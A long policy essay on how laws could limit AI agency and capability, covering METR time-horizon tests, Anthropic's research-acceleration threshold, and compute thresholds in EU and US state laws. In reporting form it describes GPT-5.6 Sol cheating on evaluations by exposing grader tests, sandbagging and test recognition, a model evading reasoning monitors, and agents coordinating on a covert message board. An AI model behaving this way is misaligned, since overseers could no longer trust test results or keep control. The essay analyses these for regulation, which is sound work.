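A company would respond differently to each scale. Under Interface's levels, it could qualify for lighter rules by adding an approval button. Under Aguirre's test, it would have to use a weaker or narrower model, or make the agent hard to run unsupervised. A regulator worried about stolen money would want the scale that reflects the payment check, but one worried about an agent escaping control might care more about the expert-level model.

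One way to avoid choosing is to rate several properties separately, without combining them into one score. Fourie describes Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's "agentic profiles", which rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is roughly a system's power to affect its surroundings, so the payment card would count toward that rating even if the model stayed the same. A regulator could then restrict particular combinations, such as high autonomy with high efficacy.

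### Highly capable systems without agency

People would lose less from a limit on agency if AI systems that don't act could provide most of the benefits of advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that they can, and propose a design called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, and would not reward it for achieving anything in the world.

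A medical researcher might ask the system which of 50 compounds is likely to block an enzyme. The system would estimate a probability for each and identify the experiment that would reduce uncertainty the most. The researcher would run the experiment and enter the result. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail, to estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. They suggest it could eventually help researchers build superintelligence more safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to attempt with agents.

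Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. A published election forecast may change how people vote, and a system that learned this could make its forecasts come true. Bengio and his colleagues propose that the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect, so that it could gain nothing by influencing the real one. They would also keep its training objective independent of its interactions with the world.

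The Scientist AI paper argues that the system should become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it. The paper contrasts this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computation. If this is right, a government could limit agency and let capability keep rising. But the paper is a research plan, and its claim that the system would be "safe by design" rests on argument. AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be scientifically valuable without agency, but Scientist AI would also have to be general.

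Some research may also need a system that acts. Work like Astra's attack on a web browser depends on trying one approach, seeing it fail and trying another. A person could run each attempt for a system that only gave advice, but the work would take far longer. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting, because people can wait for the remaining benefits but might not be able to recover from a catastrophe.

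A limit on agency could not replace limits on dangerous knowledge. A terrorist who wanted instructions for making a pathogen would need only a system that answered questions, so the biological thresholds would still have to apply to Scientist AI.

Bengio's proposal of Scientist AI as the safer alternative also conflicts with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which he signed. The Statement defines superintelligence without mentioning agency, so a law that copied its definition could prohibit a sufficiently capable Scientist AI. A legislature that wanted to allow such a system would have to include agency in the definition.

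### Turning a model into an agent

Interface argues that a system's risk depends on its capability, the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it. A regulator who inspected only the model would therefore miss much of what makes the system an agent.

A rule could limit a deployed agent by specifying which accounts it may use, how much it may spend, how long it may run without a human check, and whether it may start copies of itself. An inspector could verify most of these limits from the agent's permissions and activity records, without a theory of agency. Bengio and his colleagues list similar precautions, including narrower knowledge, a smaller range of actions and a shorter planning horizon.

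Time limits are easy to get around, however. If an agent had to stop after an hour but could leave notes for the next one, twelve successive agents could pursue the same goal for twelve hours. The rule would also have to cover whatever passes from one run to the next.

A limit on agency must cover both deployed systems and the developer's own tests, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It could apply whenever anyone connects a model to tools that can affect the outside world.

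This still leaves the people who can run a model on their own computers. They could turn even a model that only answers questions into an agent with a short program that repeats four steps:

1. Describe the goal and the current situation to the model.
2. Ask what a skilled person would do next.
3. Carry out the answer.
4. Add the result to the description and start again.

A system built around a model can pursue a goal even if the model itself only makes predictions. Scientist AI might be especially easy to use this way, since its designers intend it to predict the behaviour of agents accurately. They suggest that a second copy could act as a guardrail, withholding outputs that would affect the world unethically. That could work on a service the developer controls, but someone with their own copy of the model could leave out the guardrail.

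Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As possible remedies, he mentions training models with little ability to plan ahead, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do. To account for the problem, his legal definition counts a system as passive only if its ability to act remains very limited "even under modest modification". It is hard to decide what counts as modest. If the word covers a short program like the one above, hardly any capable general model would qualify as passive. If it doesn't, the exemption would cover models that an amateur could turn into agents in an afternoon.

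How a regulator defines and limits a model's agency could depend on how the developer distributes the model. If it stays on the developer's servers, the regulator could limit its tools and require records of how customers use it. Those limits would not hold for a model that anybody can download, so the regulator would have to treat it as if somebody had already connected it to the most powerful tools available.

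### The demand for autonomy

Companies have a strong reason to resist these limits, because customers will pay for work they don't have to supervise. The overnight coding agent, for example, is worth buying because the engineer doesn't have to stay and watch it. Aguirre estimates that companies are competing to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output by automating human labour. An assistant that stops for instructions every few minutes automates much less of that labour.

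He replies that tools under human control would still support an enormous industry, and that developers would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised. This is a forecast, and he offers no evidence of how much less customers would pay for a supervised tool. Interface predicts more modestly that developers might choose to build Level 3 or 4 agents with control points if the law demanded more care from the makers of Level 5 agents. Insurers could strengthen that incentive by charging more to cover more autonomous agents.

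A control point helps only if somebody gives it their attention. If the coding agent asked for permission 400 times a night, the engineer would soon approve requests without reading them, or stop using the agent. The limit therefore works better if it allows routine actions, such as editing a test copy of the program, and requires approval only for the few that are expensive or hard to reverse.

The guardrail that Bengio and his colleagues propose could make that selection automatically. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a night and the guardrail wrongly stops one harmless action in a thousand. The engineer would have about ten stopped actions to review in the morning, which a customer might well accept. The damage would come from harmful actions that the guardrail let through as routine, so the rate of missed dangers, which is also harder to measure, matters much more than the rate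 of false alarms.

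## How would anyone know that a line has been crossed?

Suppose a law prohibited AI models that could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. To enforce it, a regulator would have to:

1. choose tasks that represent the ability;
2. get the model to do its best at them;
3. decide which attempts count as successes;
4. estimate how far the result could be wrong;
5. compare the result with the limit, using whatever standard of proof the law requires.

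An arguable choice at any of these steps could change the verdict.

METR, one of the groups that examined the attack on Hugging Face, already measures something close to this. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the method. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, and records how consistently it finishes each one. It then fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

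chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its time horizon. With a slope of 1, a model with a 24-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of six-hour tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks. The law would therefore have to specify a success rate as well as a length, because the same model would have a horizon of only six hours if the regulator required 80% success.

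METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that a time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people. The note also illustrates the uncertainty in these estimates with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and fitting the curve again, so a wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks were in the test.

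### A 24-hour limit in court

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

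METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also tried discarding them and, separately, counting them as successes. The table also includes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026.

| Model and scoring | Best estimate | 95% interval | Rough chance that the horizon exceeds 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1 in 8 |
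| Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9 in 10 |
| Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | not calculable |
| Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at least 1 in 4 |

The last column is a simple calculation from the other two, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. METR did not do this calculation and does not consider any of Sol's three figures robust.

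In an ordinary civil case, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. A civil court would find Sol below the limit if cheating counted as failure, and above it if the testers discarded the attempts that involved cheating. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, would struggle to convict whichever way those attempts were treated. Neither court would be likely to find Mythos Preview above the limit, even though its 16-hour result is a minimum. METR considers its older set of tasks unreliable above that length because it contains too few long tasks.

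The best way to score a model's cheating on a test depends on the danger the legislature wants to prevent. A legislature worried about models replacing programmers might ignore a stolen answer, because it is weak evidence of whether the model could have written the program. A legislature worried about models escaping control might count the theft as evidence of the skill it fears. The legislature would have to choose the scoring rule before anyone ran the test, or each side would choose the rule that helped its case.

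METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is a reasonable expert opinion, but in a case against OpenAI, a lawyer could object that it rests partly on the company's own evidence.

The law could instead make the developer prove that its model is below the limit, for example by showing that the top of the interval is under 24 hours. Sol and Mythos Preview would both fail, because their intervals reach 40 and 55 hours. Opus 4.5 would pass, but its best estimate was only a fifth of the limit. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, progress from Opus 4.5's estimate to 24 hours takes about eight months, so uncertainty alone would bring the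 prohibition forward by that much.

### Whose tasks should count?

Better tests can reduce the uncertainty, but they may also change the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new measurements, published on 20 November. The updated test includes much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks on it that take a person about a week. If a week is counted as 40 hours, Astra would be well over the limit.

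OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR measures an agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent can complete with 50% reliability. By that measure, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of a few hours at most. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from work done at Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

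In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam blames researchers' preference for building benchmarks from tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's results partly support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

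Some dangerous work is easy to score. An attacker either gets into a computer or doesn't, and can keep trying until an attempt works. METR's coding tasks may therefore be a fair basis for a limit on hacking but a poor one for a limit on automated research, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking. A statute that set a limit in hours would also have to specify the tasks, because otherwise the prosecution could rely on METR's and the defence on OpenAI's.

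### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from extra computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

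In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

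METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

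The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models alongside Anthropic's lowered the estimate to 1.4, which might mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

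METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Attribution is difficult because a new technique can also speed up progress. Epoch AI, for example, had earlier found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part at Anthropic in late 2025.

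Anthropic's September finding and METR's November one could both be right, though they look contradictory. METR used later data, including scores from models that Anthropic had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says these models explain why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in another recent Anthropic system card. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities. METR's baseline was an average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic's is the pace of the fastest sustained period before AI helped much.

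The two conditions also leave room for disagreement about how much of the increase AI must cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That falls short of the threshold if AI must account for the whole doubling. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Her reading is plausible, since the threshold requires only that the doubling be "plausibly attributable" to AI. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so the index could not show whether the threshold has been crossed even if everyone agreed on the wording.

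A law would also have to specify what must double. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered these estimates very weak evidence.

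Making researchers faster speeds up research by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for experiments and more computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making staff four times as fast would speed up AI progress only 1.75 times. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In that model, making discoveries two to three times as fast without more experiments requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. A ban on "twofold acceleration" could therefore take effect long before AI progress doubled if it measured how fast a company's programmers work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives no number and refers to systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason points out that whether METR's doubling would qualify is debatable.

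### Why a low score may not mean a safe model

All these measurements are reliable only if the model is trying. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or answer badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored slightly lower on some biological tests. Zvi worried that this was sandbagging, though such a small drop could easily have another cause.

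Success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable, unwilling or badly equipped. Testers look for clues in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor did in some tests. METR found Sol's misconduct reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

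A legal limit would also give developers a reason to want low test scores, whereas they normally want high ones to impress customers. They could get low scores without fraud, by giving the model poor instructions or too little time.

A model's test score also depends on the choice of surrounding software. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The standard software allows fair comparisons between companies, but a limit on capability concerns what a system can do at its best, so if the limit were 80%, the regulator should use the 99.9% score.

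A model can also do dangerous work before anyone outside the company tests it. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's findings involved three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic's staff were already using such models for research.

### Margins, access and inconclusive tests

Engineers deal with uncertain measurements by acting before they reach the true limit. A regulator could choose the trigger for an AI model like this:

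trigger = limit ÷ (measurement error × growth before the next test)

In METR's readings for Sol and Mythos Preview, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the best estimate. If capabilities also double between tests, a 24-hour limit requires a trigger of about 3.4 hours. Testing every month, including during training, would leave capabilities less time to grow between tests and raise the trigger to about 5.7 hours. Opus 4.5 would have exceeded the first trigger but not the second. If better tests also cut the error to a factor of 1.5, the trigger could rise to about 13 hours, which gives developers who want narrower margins a reason to pay for better measurement.

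A margin works only if someone notices when a model reaches it. Anthropic treats its threshold for research acceleration as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

That review depended on unusually deep access. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 before its release, used five tasks, and did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a company document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Even so, an outsider can find mistakes in a document. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026)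 found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence did not adequately establish this.

Access does not help the public much if the company controls publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator or a judge, who could examine them in private. METR warned that the public should not treat its test of Sol as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right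 to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

Regulators could also treat an inconclusive test as a crossing. Otherwise a model that cheated too much to be measured would go ahead, while an equally capable one that didn't cheat might not. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to make Sol testable before continuing. But a test can be inconclusive because the testers have fallen behind. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the rule would have stopped every leading model until METR wrote harder tasks. Because an inconclusive test may not be the developer's fault, it would be fairer to impose a temporary hold than a fine or a prison sentence.

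### The price of each mistake

A false alarm stops a model that was below the limit, and a miss lets through one that was above it. If the aim is to keep the expected cost low, the regulator should stop a model when the chance that it is over the limit exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $5 billion in delayed products and research, and a miss costs $20 billion. The regulator should then stop any model with more than a 1-in-5 chance of being over the limit. On the rough figures above, it would stop Mythos Preview but allow Sol, with cheating scored as failure, to continue. If a miss cost $500 billion, the cut-off would be about 1 in 100, and it would stop both models.

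But most models that cross a limit might do no harm. If only one crossing in 100 led to a $500 billion disaster, the average miss would cost $5 billion, the same as a false alarm, and the regulator should wait to stop until a crossing was more likely than not. People who think a crossing could permanently end human control would reject any dollar figure for that harm and would want to stop at a very small probability. More precise tests cannot resolve that disagreement, because it is about what happens after a crossing.

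Regulators could make false alarms less disruptive by responding to a doubtful result with a short hold and a second test, and imposing longer restrictions only if the doubt remained. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, so a precautionary hold need not last for years. Different testers should run the second test, with deeper access and different tasks, because a model that hid its ability in the first test could do so again if the regulator repeated it.

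## Why do the laws in force count computing power, and how well does it work?

Capability tests are slow and their results are open to dispute, so the laws in force mostly rely on a simpler measure, the amount of computing power used to train a model. The European Union and three American states impose extra duties on developers that exceed a set amount, but none requires them to get permission to continue. Some campaigners would use the same measure as the basis for a prohibition, which is a much more demanding use of it.

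### What a developer knows before training

A developer can estimate training compute from two figures that it chooses in advance. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. The standard estimate is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

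Suppose a company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Training would take an estimated 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but below the American threshold of 10²⁶. If the company has 20,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations per second, training will take about 65 days. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

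The company knows all this before it starts training, so a law can apply early. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer should notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished.

Training on this scale is also hard to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling and networking drew 1.4 kilowatts, the cluster would use 28 megawatts, enough to power more than 20,000 American homes. A regulator could learn about the training from the chip seller, the data centre or the electricity company without seeing the model.

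Compute also roughly tracks capability. Aguirre writes that more training compute reliably improves scores on clearly defined measures, although it is hard to predict which new abilities will appear. And a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. For example, a hospital that trains a program to read X-rays will never come near 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What the European Union requires

The AI Act sets two thresholds for computing power. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* puts the lower one at 10²³ FLOP. A model above it that can generate language counts as general-purpose, and its developer must provide some basic documentation. The upper threshold, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, is 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and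 reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

A developer can contest the compute line because it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the developer must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. This requires the same difficult capability tests that the compute line was supposed to avoid, but the developer has to produce the evidence.

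The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP, provided it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power in August 2026. It can also order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

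### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists them, developers must:

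- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk;
- publish a report before releasing a new model;
- send risk assessments to the state's emergency office;
- report critical safety incidents.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't specify how safe a model must be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers need only describe whether and how they assess and manage such risks.

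New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version, which the governor signed in December 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The final version, from March 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also adds an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will pay for the office, and that legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors from the original bill before it passed.

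Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026 with the same 10²⁶ threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits, which are annual and begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text that one chamber passed, sets out how they work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that this happens on its own premises and without notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a version with its secrets removed.

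The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, chiefly that it has a framework and follows it. The framework must explain which capability thresholds the company uses to identify a catastrophic risk. In all three states, the legislature sets the compute threshold that determines which companies must write a framework, but each company chooses its own capability thresholds, which determine what it will do about a dangerous model. A company can be fined for ignoring its framework, and if it weakens the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

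| Law | Compute line | Independent audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, open to challenge | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

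For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum is $600 million. A $3 million fine is about 80 minutes' revenue.

### Does anyone have to ask permission?

Illinois comes closest to requiring a permit. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details. The bill doesn't let the state reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York requires a similar statement, which developers renew every two years.

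In Europe, the Commission can order a model off the market, but developers do not need its approval to train or release one. California requires a report before release, but nobody has to approve the report. All four laws lead to disclosure, testing or audit, so a rule that made developers wait for scientists to agree would be new in each of these places.

Even the duty to report incidents is narrow. Under the Illinois bill, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported an injury from the attack on Hugging Face. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents' covert message board might qualify, though OpenAI could dispute that it met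 either condition.

The federal government has required less since 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another order, which created a process that ExecutiveGov describes as voluntary for sharing models with the government before release.

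The state laws have no equivalent of the lower biological threshold and apply only to models built for a wide range of tasks. They would not cover a specialised virology model, however much computing power its developer used.

### Proposals for a cap

Before the British AI summit of 2023, Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, recommended that governments prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere except in one internationally run laboratory (*Taking control*, 2025). He argued that existing systems already used about as much computation as a human brain and matched people on difficult exams. If so, a better method might be enough to produce a dangerous system at the current scale. The cap would have been severe, since Aguirre cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which was already on sale, and that is twenty times the limit.

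Miotti also proposed a lower line, without giving a figure. To get permission to go above it, a company would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe. But Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to demonstrate this kind of safety, so in practice the lower line might stop development too.

Aguirre proposes two higher caps. One limits the total computation that goes into any output of a model, including its training, to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than any developer had used to train a model when he published the proposal in March 2025. The other limits a system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would instead pause development at 10²⁵ FLOP.

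Aguirre prefers a limit on computing power because a prohibition needs a clear definition that inspectors can check. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made by very few suppliers. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. A chip can also be built to stop after a set amount of work until it receives a new authorisation, or to connect only to chips on an approved list.

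He also wants to limit the rate, because a system can be too fast for anyone to supervise even if a person could understand each step. He compares this to running a company whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than its chief executive.

The rate cap would restrict some systems much more than others. By Aguirre's figures, GPT-4 needed about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the speed of human thought, so the cap would let it run at about 25,000 times that speed. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before it answers, and Aguirre estimates that it needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve puzzles as fast as a competent person. The same cap would therefore hold o3 to about human speed. If engineers made o3 ten times as efficient, it could run at ten times human speed and still comply with the cap.

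Aguirre's method of counting closes some loopholes. It counts every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of other models that supplied data or advice. The 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face attack would probably count as one system, because they influenced each other through the message board. Even counted together, they would have stayed within the rate cap if each used less than about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

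The total cap would also limit how long an agent could work from its own notes. Aguirre stops tracing an output back only where a person has significantly changed the input. Without such a change, an agent running at the maximum rate would use up the cap's 10²⁷ FLOP in 116 days, even if successive copies took turns. However, somebody would have to record all the links between outputs and inputs, and an agent that read a web page written by another AI would add an unknown amount to the total.

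### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed falls by the same factor every year, the time until an ability slips below the line is:

years = log(compute needed today ÷ line) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the legal threshold is 10²⁵. The table shows when a developer could reach that ability without crossing the threshold. The last column shows where a legislature would have to set the threshold in two years to stop the same models that a 10²⁵ threshold stops today.

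| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time until the ability falls below 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent line after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

A higher cap does not last any longer, because the time depends only on the ratio between the computing power an ability needs and the cap. An ability that needs 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷, would fall below that cap in exactly the same time as an ability that needs ten times a lower cap would fall below the lower one.

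The rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls is uncertain and probably differs between abilities. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had halved about every eight months, an improvement of a little under threefold a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most common tests with about a sixth of the compute, 21 months after GPT-4's release. That implies an improvement of at least 2.8 times a year, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

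Lowering the threshold keeps up with efficiency gains for a while, but it makes the rule harder to enforce. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's B200 chips, worth some $5 million, can do 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, they would take 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 days to reach the threshold in the table's first row, and 47 minutes to reach the one in the last row. A regulator can watch a few dozen huge data centres, but not every company that could rent 100 chips for an hour.

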